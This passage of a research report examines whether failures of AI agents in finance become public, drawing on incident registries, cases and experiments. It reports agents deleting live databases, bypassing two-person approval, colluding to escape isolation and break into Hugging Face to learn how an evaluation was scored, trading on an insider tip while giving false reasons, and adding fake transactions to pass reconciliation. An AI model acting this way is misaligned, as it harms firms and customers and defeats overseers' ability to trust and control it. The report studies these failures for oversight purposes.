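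Agents also come in software that a firm has bought. Graham (2026), in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, observed in September that agentic features were becoming common in capital-markets workflow tools. A brokerage could acquire an agent through a routine update without anyone there deciding to deploy one. In the 2024 survey, British firms already expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the fastest-growing risks.

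In the latest survey, suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers provided 17% of all AI uses in 2022 and a third in 2024. The 53% isn't directly comparable with those figures because it covers only the most important systems, but dependence on suppliers has almost certainly grown.

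A firm that relies on its supplier's account of how a product behaves can't be sure how many agents it has or what they can do. Its survey answers and its own inventory may therefore understate its exposure. When an agent in a supplier's product fails, the supplier may notice a pattern across its customers before any one firm does, and it usually has no duty to tell the public.

### A rough ratio of exposure

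Surveys count firms, but applying the model of visibility requires a measure of how much agents do. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, comes somewhat closer for British businesses by covering which business areas use AI and how often. AI developers can count actions directly. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) that customers' software made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026.

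Cosmic, a software company, lists the values from Anthropic's chart as 49.7% of calls for software engineering, 9.1% for back-office automation and 4.0% for finance and accounting. By that count, agents made about 12 times as many calls in software engineering as in finance and accounting.

Those categories describe tasks, though, so converting them into sectors takes guesswork. An agent that keeps a shoe shop's accounts counts under finance, and one that writes a bank's code counts under software. If half of the finance and accounting calls come from financial firms, and these firms also make 10% of all coding calls, then financial firms account for about 7.0% of all calls and coding elsewhere accounts for about 44.7%, roughly six times as many.

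Comparisons based on the ratio also have to account for human approval of agents' actions. Agent use in software is less reckless than the PocketOS case suggests. Anthropic found that 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still monitoring it.

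If that 40% were comparable with the 2% of British financial firms that allow high autonomy, the software sector would let agents act without approval 20 times as often as finance. Given the Cloud Security Alliance's 93%, there might be little difference between the sectors. The table uses a ratio of 4 as a middle guess, close to the geometric mean of 1 and 20.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
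| Share of all coding done by financial firms (guess) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Financial firms' share of all calls | 11.9% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Coding elsewhere, share of all calls | 39.8% | 44.7% | 47.2% |
| Ratio of actions, software to finance | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| How much more often software skips approval (guess) | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Ratio of unapproved actions | 3 | 26 | 210 |

Agents outside finance take roughly 25 unapproved coding actions for every unapproved action by an agent in finance, though the true figure could be as low as 3 or as high as 200. That range is barely narrow enough to pass Mengesha and colleagues' test for when to abstain.

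The middle figure could be wrong for several reasons. Coding agents make long chains of small calls, such as repeated edits to one file, which inflates software's share. If a coding task takes three times as many calls as a finance task, the ratio falls from 26 to about 16. Some back-office automation must also happen at banks, and counting it as finance would lower the ratio further. Anthropic's data also represent finance poorly, since only 35% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models, compared with 76% for OpenAI's. Finally, the data are almost a year old. American banks have since tightened their limits, and Anthropic has made a mode with fewer approval prompts the default in Claude Code, so the ratio has probably risen.

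If agents fail equally often per unapproved action in finance and elsewhere, a ratio of 26 means that failures in finance must be 26 times as likely to become public for finance to be a leading indicator. That is impossible if more than about 4% of failures elsewhere become public. At a ratio of 3, good reporting rules could make up the difference.

The ratio also shouldn't be applied to every kind of failure. For deleted databases, it is reasonable to compare coding agents at banks with coding agents elsewhere, and those at banks are heavily outnumbered. But coding agents are mostly irrelevant to misdirected payments. For those, the comparison is with shopping assistants and the accounting agents of ordinary businesses, and none of these surveys measures how many payments they make without approval. Finance could have the larger exposure to misdirected payments, particularly if the assistants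 in its customers' accounts count as part of finance.

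## Records of agent failures in 2025 and 2026

Public collections of agent failures now hold hundreds of cases, but most make it hard to see how many come from finance. Of these collections, *The Agent Incident Registry* best separates accidents from attacks. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built it by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court filings and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records as of 5 September 2026. Each record includes a source the researchers retrieved and a sentence quoted from it.

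Most of the records aren't accidents:

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 92 failures with no adversary, the relevant group here, 44 involved physical machines, such as self-driving vehicles, that don't run on generative AI. In another ten, the agent wasn't the one that acted. The remaining 38 were failures by agents built on generative AI, and 34 of those did real harm.

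Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these counts can give a failure rate. The registry samples what people publish, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. People seldom report controls that worked. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, so a single prolific author can change the totals. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

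### Finance's share of the record

The registry has no field for industry, so it can't be used to calculate finance's share of incidents. Its public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), has filters for vendor and autonomy, for example, but not for sector. Kumar and colleagues also exclude non-generative models that decide eligibility, so the Wells Fargo mortgage tool would not have qualified.

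Two older databases do label incidents by sector, though mostly for AI systems that weren't agents. One is the AIAAIC repository, a hand-compiled collection of AI incidents and controversies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 40 incidents (4.4%) in banking and financial services there as of May 2024. The other is the AI Incident Database. In its *CSETv1 Charts*, which cover only the incidents that annotators have labelled, finance and insurance have 7 of the 268 sector labels (about 2.6%), compared with 82 for information and communication. *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, an analysis of 1,406 incidents from the same database by the software vendor Paligo, doesn't name finance among the most common sectors.

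The OECD's monitor labels entries by industry too, but some labelled entries don't record a failure. *AI-Driven Fraud Surges Amid Governance Gaps in Global Financial Sector* (2026) is labelled as financial and insurance services but describes a general rise in fraud, not a specific event. Counting entries under that label would therefore mix warnings with failures. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, so it doesn't show what share of the reports concern finance.

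The shares of 2.6% and 4.4% probably understate finance. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, said in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that some of their coverage never reaches the database. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) point out in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that financial firms also report trading incidents to regulators in confidence. When they searched the main databases in December 2024, several algorithmic-trading incidents that the press or regulators had published were missing. They tested their own proposed database on invented incidents, so they have no estimate of how many real ones are missing.

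The bias could be large. If a failure in finance were a fifth as likely to reach the AI Incident Database as a failure elsewhere, finance's true share of failures would be about 12% instead of 2.6%.

Incident databases often miss even published incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database whose titles contained the word "agent". Only six were in both, so the two lists together held 30 incidents. The method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches gives a total of about 53 incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which both databases missed about 23. This method assumes that the databases find incidents independently, but both rely on news reports, so the number missed is probably higher.

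### Deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a company founded by Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. He described the incident publicly as it unfolded, and within days Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

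The PocketOS deletion followed nine months later, and again the harmed founder told the public first. The causes differed somewhat, since Replit's agent ignored an instruction and the PocketOS agent used a stray key. Still, anyone running a coding agent in April 2026 could have known that such agents sometimes delete live data. Publicity alone evidently didn't make every firm restrict its agents' access, which is a reason not to expect too much from early warnings in any sector.

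Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026 and classes seven of them as failures of agents or workflow software. One agent deleted the servers, database and backup snapshots of DataTalks.Club, an online community. Another deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. None of the seven failures was at a bank, but this is weak evidence about banks. Even if 7% of such failures happened in finance and were just as likely to enter the database, a batch of seven would include none from finance about 60% of the time.

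One of the seven happened at Amazon, a company as large as any bank. Wang and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Customers could see the outage in December, but the press revealed the agent's role only about two months later. Amazon attributed the outage to badly configured permissions rather than to the AI.

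### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case came from an AI laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

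OpenAI had asked the agents to do security tasks, but they attacked another company without being asked to, so the case counts as an autonomous failure. Crosman reported that banks treated it as a warning about their own agents. OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the break-in private because the victim was a separate company with its own logs and users. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the lawsuit may bring out more documents.

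### Failures in finance

As of early December 2026, no bank, broker or licensed payment company seems to have publicly confirmed an autonomous failure by its own agent, and no regulator has announced one. A small case could easily have been recorded in a court file or a local newspaper without being noticed. The agents that banks found in customers' accounts in October don't count, because they weren't the banks' own.

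Crypto supplies a clear case. On 19 February 2026, an OpenAI employee, Nik Pash, created a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde. Three days later, according to Chloe (2026), a writer at the crypto news site ChainCatcher, the agent sent its entire holding of 52.4 million tokens to a stranger who had asked on social media for a small donation. Chloe valued the tokens at about $440,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put them at roughly $250,000 and reported that the agent had sent 1,000 times the intended amount, which on either valuation would have been a few hundred dollars.

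The stranger's plea prompted the payment, but nobody told Lobstar Wilde to send everything, so the error was the agent's. It resembles Citigroup's mistake with units in 2022, except that Citigroup's limits stopped most of its mistaken basket. Any limits Lobstar Wilde had did not stop it from sending everything, and a blockchain transfer can't be reversed.

A smaller case involved a customer of Bitget, a crypto exchange, who told a coding agent to close one trading position. The agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a token that tracks the dollar, from the customer's ordinary wallet into a futures wallet. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a security vendor's study, cites the customer's complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. The exchange probably recorded a valid instruction from a customer, and the public knows about the error only because the customer complained. Wang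 and colleagues mention a trading agent that lost about $106,200 of the cryptocurrency ether, but that loss doesn't belong here because an attacker had got into the agent's control panel and told it to move the money.

In payments, an agent failure appeared in a consumer service before either crypto case. In early 2025 a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card without asking. The card issuer would have seen a normal grocery order. Banks still have this problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference in November that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

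This order of events fits the prediction that finance lags. The first public cases of data deletion were in software, those of attacks by escaped agents were at an AI laboratory, and those of unrequested purchases were in a consumer service. The mixed view predicted that payment and trading errors would appear first in finance. Lobstar Wilde gives that prediction some support, but only if an experimental crypto agent with no examiner counts as finance. For regulated firms, the prediction has failed so far.

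### How quickly each case came out

| Date | Replit | Amazon's Kiro | Lobstar Wilde | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began | July 2025 | December 2025 | 22 February 2026 | 24 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Firm found it | July 2025 | Probably the same day | Not given | By 25 April | Not given |
| Supervisor heard | No supervisor | Not given | No supervisor | No supervisor | Not given |
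| Public heard | July 2025, from the founder | Outage at once, agent's part about two months later | By 23 February | 25 April, from the founder | July 2026 |
| Cause explained in public | Within days, in outline | Disputed | Accounts differ | Four days later | August 2026 |

The public heard about failures quickly when the harmed party was outside the company that built the agent. Lemkin and Crane had each lost data to another firm's product and had good reason to complain. Anyone can inspect transfers on the blockchain that Lobstar Wilde used. Amazon both developed and used its agent, and its customers could see only that a service had stopped working, so its failure took the longest of any in the table to become public.

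A bank whose own agent fails would be in much the same position as Amazon. Its customers might notice an outage or a wrong balance, but they could not tell that an agent had caused it. Much of the delay that people blame on bank secrecy could therefore occur at any large company that runs agents internally, whether or not a supervisor examines the company.

### Are the explanations any good?

The best-known cases suggest that failures at lightly governed firms can be explained quickly even when nobody requires a report. Railway's engineer explained the PocketOS deletion in four days, and METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in by the end of the following month. In the regulated financial sector, the SEC took more than 14 months over Knight Capital, and the British authorities took two years over Citigroup.

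*9 seconds*, an unofficial accident report on the PocketOS incident, also appeared within weeks. A former financial regulator who writes as mhsu2112 compiled it from public posts and technical documents, modeling it on the US National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes. The report concludes that the agent mainly added speed and did not create the weakness. A person or an ordinary script with the same key could have deleted the same data, and PocketOS's latest backup outside Railway was about three months old.

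The PocketOS incident is useful to a bank, partly because mhsu2112 considers what an examiner would have made of it. Suppose a bank's coding agent used a key with excessive permissions to change a payments system. Under current guidance on outside suppliers, examiners would look at the company that sold the coding tool. They could find nothing wrong with that company and still not know what authority the agent had inside the bank. PocketOS apparently thought its agent was confined to test systems when it could reach live ones, and a bank could make the same mistake in its own inventory.

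The report's findings are provisional, as its author, mhsu2112, acknowledges. The author had no power to demand logs and wrote the report with help from two AI models, one of them a newer version of the model that had deleted the data. The SEC, by contrast, could read Knight's internal emails and discover that 97 of them had gone unread, which no volunteer could have done.

The typical agent failure gets far less attention than PocketOS did. For 390 of the registry's 487 records (80%), the sources don't show whether any safeguard held, and no record establishes what access the agent had to its tools. Wang and colleagues used only two broad levels of autonomy because incident reports rarely include details such as approval requirements. In many small cases, the user's complaint is the only account. Halamish and Tokarev describe an agent that created a new cloud project with billing attached,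 without clear authorisation and for reasons that remain unknown.

Companies in lightly regulated sectors can explain a famous failure faster than financial firms do, sometimes in enough detail to be useful. Public records of ordinary failures in these sectors are unreliable, but financial firms publish even less about theirs. A bank's internal file on a minor failure is probably better than a GitHub complaint, but nobody outside the bank can learn from it.

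### Few failures or little disclosure?

The lack of public failure reports from banks could mean that their agents rarely fail or that banks rarely disclose failures. Estimating how many public failures banks should have had by now helps to decide between these explanations. Suppose all 38 of the registry's failures by generative agents happened outside regulated finance. By the earlier rough estimate, agents elsewhere take perhaps 26 unapproved actions for each one in finance (range 3 to about 210). If agents fail equally often per action everywhere and their failures are equally visible, the expected number in finance is 38 divided by that ratio.

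| Unapproved actions elsewhere for each one in finance | Failures expected in finance | Chance of none | Chance of none if finance's failures are a fifth as visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | Almost zero | 8% |
| 26 | 1.5 | 23% | 75% |
| 210 | 0.2 | 83% | 96% |

At the middle estimate, there would be about a one-in-four chance of no reported failures from banks even if their agents failed as often as everyone else's and banks were just as open about it. Low exposure alone could explain much of the absence of reports. The last column would also be the same if banks were fully open and their agents failed a fifth as often, so a lack of reports, however long it lasts, can't show whether banks have good controls or keep failures secret.

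Halamish and Tokarev found a larger number of failures, 188 cases in which an AI system did damage with no attacker involved, because they also searched community threads and practitioners' reports. Dividing 188 by 26 gives about seven expected cases in finance. If finance had none, low exposure alone would be a poor explanation for their absence. But the count includes robotaxis, and the cases seem to be loosely sorted, since the chart shows 10 cases of financial harm and the text gives 19. The cases also aren't broken down by industry, so some may have happened at banks.

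Other evidence favours the disclosure reading for small failures. An independent developer can post a complaint about a coding agent the same evening, while a bank's engineer would probably need permission and not get it. Company filings don't make up for these missing reports, and Jaworski and Sutton concluded that researchers would also need enforcement records, incident databases and court filings.

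The lack of reported failures at banks is more informative about large failures than small ones. Bank employees have spoken anonymously to reporters about outside agents and about new limits on their own agents. If an agent had stopped a major bank's payments for a day, customers would have noticed, and someone would probably have told a reporter why, as happened at Amazon. Banks have probably had few or no large autonomous failures, and an unknown number of small ones.

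## Experiments with agents that trade, lend or keep accounts

Since banks have published nothing about failures of their own agents, the best evidence on what those agents would get wrong comes from experiments. Researchers have given language models money to trade, loan applications to decide and books to keep. Some have also tried to reconstruct an agent's decisions afterwards, as a bank's auditors would have to.

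### Orders that come with a reason

In a live trial called Alpha Arena, six leading models traded real money in crypto perpetuals, which are contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. The models gave a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan with each order. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that most of the models lost money over the short season. A losing trade isn't necessarily a mistake, but the models' stated confidence didn't track their results. In one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

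In an older experiment that the survey describes, researchers had GPT-4 manage trades, pressed it for results and gave it an insider tip. In most runs the model traded on the tip, and it usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The strictest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate to almost zero. A broker's automatic limits wouldn't stop such an order if it were an ordinary size, and the record would contain a plausible but false explanation. Surveillance staff who look for well-timed trades before big announcements would have a better chance of catching the trade than anyone reading the agent's explanation.

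Hard limits seem to work on agents if they are enforced outside the model. In another test from the survey, researchers sent a financial agent 36 unauthorised requests. The agent accepted all 36 with no controls, and 20 when the rules were written into its instructions. When ordinary software checked each action against the agent's mandate and the required approvals, it blocked all 36 and allowed all eight legitimate requests. This was a small test using deliberate attacks, but external limits would also have helped Knight Capital.

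### Keeping the books

Bookkeeping errors accumulate because each month's accounts start from the previous month's. In 2025 the accounting start-up Penrose had language models keep a year of books for a real software company. The best models stayed within about 5% of a human accountant's figures in the early months but were more than 15% off by the end. When the books didn't match the bank statement, some models added unrelated transactions until the totals agreed.

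Reconciliation is one of the main reasons to expect financial firms to catch their agents' errors, but here the agents defeated it. Banks already guard against this by not letting the person who makes payments also reconcile the accounts, and they could apply the same rule to agents.

Also in 2025, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude sold goods below cost and, for a while, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A bank would quickly notice missing payments, but underpricing could go unnoticed for much longer because the recorded prices would match what customers paid.

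Trading agents also keep a running record of what they own. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with such records and with other parts of a trading agent, one at a time. Tampering with the agent's stored information led to a loss of 61% in one case. Other changes left an agent with 99.98% of its money in one position. None of this set off the usual safeguards. A trading firm compares its own record with its broker's every day, which ought to expose false holdings, but the survey found no study that introduced errors into an agent's record and tested whether this comparison caught them.

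### Do language models follow the crowd?

A bank can check its own agents' trades, but it can't easily tell whether other banks' agents are making the same ones. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in turn. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the majority is herding.

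Across two versions of the game, four language models followed their own hints in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models disregarded the hint in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they disregarded it but still traded, they went against the crowd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found something similar in a type of simulated market where people tend to produce bubbles. Language models kept the price close to the asset's known value, but their strategies varied less than people's do.

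The explanations that Hansen and Lee collected are less reassuring, because in nearly two-thirds of them the model valued the asset from its hint alone. A bad hint leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the model valued it at 30. In one session, earlier sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and two agents were willing to buy even on a bad hint. One explained that 30 was more than 15.52, ignoring what the earlier sales implied about the other traders' hints. Agents can therefore make the same bad trade without copying one another.

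A bank would also tune its agents for profit. Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, and the models sometimes followed it, though not readily. Agents built on different models could still defer to one another, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the remedy is to keep the settings in which agents interact independent.

### One misleading story, many traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, directly measured how similarly models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and set aside the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder was more alike among capable models than among weak ones. Models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies.

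Averaging the trades of more and more models would reduce the variation in this remainder only to about half that of a single model. Even a large number of these models is equivalent to only about two independent ones, by the formula for effective numbers given earlier. The evidence for a link with capability is weaker than it looks, because seven models yield only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

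Ross and colleagues then put Claude and Gemini models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value. In a second set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. One Claude model traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

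The comments also told the agents to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Each simulated market used one model at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether mixing models from different suppliers would have helped.

A bank whose agent sold in these conditions would probably see nothing wrong. The orders would be within its limits, and the agent would justify each one by citing widely read commentary. Sudden price moves exposed Knight's and Citigroup's errors within minutes, but when a price drifts away from an asset's value, there is no sudden move to notice. Ross and colleagues knew the true value because they had set it, but nobody in a real market knows it.

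### What an ordinary log leaves out

Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan in March and the applicant complains in September. The log shows when the agent opened the file, when it refused the loan and what reason it wrote. For a fixed formula, which an auditor could simply rerun, this would be nearly enough. For an agent it falls short, in four steps:

1. The refusal depended on everything the model had in its input, including the text of the documents it retrieved, notes from earlier sessions and the bank's instructions. A log may show that the agent opened a document without preserving what the document contained that day.
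2. The written reason is another piece of model output. Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial tasks in which models' accounts of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that actually drove their answers.
3. The auditor therefore has to test the reason, for example by raising the applicant's income and running the case again. That requires the March model, the March documents and the March settings.
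4. Models usually choose their words partly at random. If the unchanged case now ends in approval, the cause could be chance, a new model version or an altered document. The auditor can separate these only by holding the model and documents fixed and rerunning the case many times.

Ren and colleagues looked for studies that recorded five things about a trading decision: its time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intent behind the order, the model version and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Failures are even harder to trace in teams of agents. In one general test on failed team runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

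### Replaying old decisions

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines a replay as running an agent again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with saved records. It distinguishes between replays that use stored tool responses and replays that query live data, which may have changed. Ren and colleagues report that in more than 4,700 such reruns, small models nearly always repeated their results but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. Leading models repeated their results 50% to 96% of the time.

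Even 96% agreement between runs would make an auditor's job harder. If a bank reran 10,000 decisions with nothing changed, about 400 would come out differently. If a software update altered another 100, its effect would be hard to detect among them.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports four studies of whether a bank could still reproduce its decisions. In the simplest, which used no language model, Han fitted a credit formula to 5,808 loan records and then refitted it to 7,745, changing nothing else. The two versions were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 further applicants. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the cut-off of 0.55, which turned a refusal into a referral.

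Han needed the old version to reproduce that refusal, and also used it to test the stated reasons. Han changed three inputs, one at a time, and each change turned the refusal into a referral, as the stated reasons implied.

A bank usually can't keep a copy of a model it rents, as it could with an old formula. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release reached the same usual verdict as the first in every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of the 32. All the changes were towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". The verdicts that changed in the last two releases were on different cases, so a bank couldn't have checked one set of decisions and assumed that the rest were safe.

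Verdicts varied much less within a single release. A newer Claude model departed from its usual verdict only once in 960 runs, when it sent a credit application that clearly qualified for approval to further review. The other replay results may vary more because the tasks were longer, and an agent that calls several tools has more points at which to diverge. For short decisions, model updates seem to be a bigger obstacle to replay than randomness.

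### Matching answers and useless answers

A replay may also reproduce a verdict without reproducing the work that led to it. Han arranged copies of a small open model into teams that passed reports to one another. Over repeated runs, the teams' working records differed in all 32 cases, but their verdicts differed in only 25. An auditor who compared only verdicts would have found a perfect match in the other seven. Some of the records surely differed only in wording. Han also tried a looser comparison of numbers and recommended actions, and there was still no case in which a team's records matched at every stage. However, a longer chain necessarily makes a complete match harder.

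The arrangement of the agents mattered as much as the model. With randomness switched off, a single agent and a ten-agent team each gave stable verdicts, but they disagreed on 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that reorganised its agents could therefore change its lending policy without anyone deciding to, and its model inventory would still list the same model.

In Han's oddest result, a small model approved all 32 real credit applications it was given, 12 of which the earlier credit formula had refused. It gave identical answers and records every time, which is a perfect replay score. With 50 agents in a chain and randomness allowed, the same model refused 30 of the 32. A bank that certified agents by replay alone could have passed this model, although no sensible bank would use one this weak for lending, and a credit manager would notice a 100% approval rate.

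Replay could also fail at many banks at the same time. Han examined 24.4 million mortgage applications in six American states from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems handled 78% to 90% of the automated credit decisions each year. If lenders came to depend on rented language models to the same degree, one update could stop many of them from reproducing their old decisions. Han proposes this mechanism but doesn't test it, and the mortgage data don't show whether lenders had kept older versions.

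### Two hundred compliant lenders

Some failures don't appear in any single agent's records, even when those records are complete. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) simulated 200 credit components in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, but the simulation doesn't describe Santander's own systems.

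The applicants came from two equally creditworthy groups. One group had thin credit files, so estimates of its members' risk were less certain, with an error of 0.65 instead of 0.30. Each component estimated an applicant's creditworthiness, then deducted the error multiplied by a caution setting to account for uncertainty. At a setting of 0.3, the deduction was 0.09 for an ordinary applicant and about 0.20 for one with a thin file. At a setting of 1, the deductions were 0.30 and 0.65.

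Each component had to give the same decision to any two applicants with the same final score, and every component passed this check every time. But all of them became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates rose from 5 percentage points to 41. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted some components, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

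De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built the components from formulas, not language models, and programmed the caution to rise. The simulation therefore shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. The individual check was also weak. Comparing approval rates across groups, as fair-lending reviews often do, could have caught the problem. But having a thin file isn't a protected characteristic, so a review by race or sex would detect the gap only if thin files were more common in one of those groups.

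### What a bank's controls would catch

Most of these experiments used invented cases or simulated money, so they can't show how often agents would fail at a bank. Many of the models are also out of date. Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Newer models probably misjudge the value of a hint less often, but if Ross and colleagues are right, the mistakes that remain will be more alike.

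None of the trading or lending experiments described here reproduced a bank's full approval chain, in which a clerk, a risk officer and a compliance team could each stop an action. Such a chain would turn some of these errors into near misses. It would help less when a misleading story causes the agent's error, because the person approving the sale may have read the same commentary.

Small errors repeated at scale are another weak point. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found that cues irrelevant to the payoff changed models' investment recommendations, and it warns that small distortions can add up with repeated use. If an agent makes 2 million fee decisions a year and overcharges one customer in 500 by $40, it takes a total of $160,000 from 4,000 people. No payment exceeds a limit, and the books balance because the wrong fee appears in both the customer's account and the bank's income.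 A reviewer who rechecks 100 random decisions each month has about an 18% chance of finding an error that month, and might well treat it as a one-off.

| Failure | Would a bank's usual controls notice? | Would an ordinary log explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order or payment over a limit | Yes, if the limit sits outside the agent | What the agent tried to do, but not why |
| Payment to the wrong account | Usually within days, if someone other than the agent reconciles the books | Where the money went, but not why |
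| Ordinary-sized trade made for a false reason | Sometimes, through market surveillance | No, and the written reason would mislead |
| Small error across thousands of customers | Often not until complaints build up | Only if the bank kept the inputs to each decision |
| Unequal outcomes across many agents | Only if the bank compares the right groups | Not from any one agent's log |
| Same mistaken trade at many firms | No, since each firm sees normal orders | Only if someone combines several firms' logs |

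These results fit the mixed prediction best, since the usual checks would catch misdirected money but often miss gradual or biased errors. Even a diligent bank lacks the data to detect the failure in the last row. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own software to collect anonymised data from many firms and look for harmful patterns across them. A supervisor with such a system could see many agents selling in response to the same story, which a bank could not see from its own orders alone.

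## Driverless cars, medical devices and aviation as comparisons

In the United States, a driverless-car company must report a serious crash within five days if the automated system was driving, even if nobody yet knows whether the software was at fault. Finance has no such rule for AI agents. Regulators watch cars, medical devices and aircraft about as closely as banks, but for those three they collect different kinds of reports and publish far more of them. Comparing the four sectors can therefore help show whether regulation in general makes failures visible or only certain rules do.

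### A crash report that doesn't ask who was at fault

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, first issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. According to NHTSA's guide to the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's earlier sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent. The companies named in the order must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

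This trigger avoids the second filter in the funnel described earlier, which is recognising that an AI system caused the harm. A company only has to know that the system was on. It must also report a crash it learns of from a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not checked the facts.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened the reporting rules somewhat when it took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies used to have one day to report the worst crashes. They now have five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle was towed away. They must report smaller crashes by the middle of the following month, usually only if the damage exceeds $1,000. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected that the new version drops some reports and does little about companies that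 under-report. The reporting requirement ends in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, with the company's name, in a file that anyone can download. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Those three fields are probably the most useful for working out the cause.

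The published counts also depend on how well each company monitors its cars. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. A similar rule for banks would make a bank that logs its AI agents carefully look worse than one that doesn't. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the federal data can't give a failure rate.

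### Waymo's record in 2026

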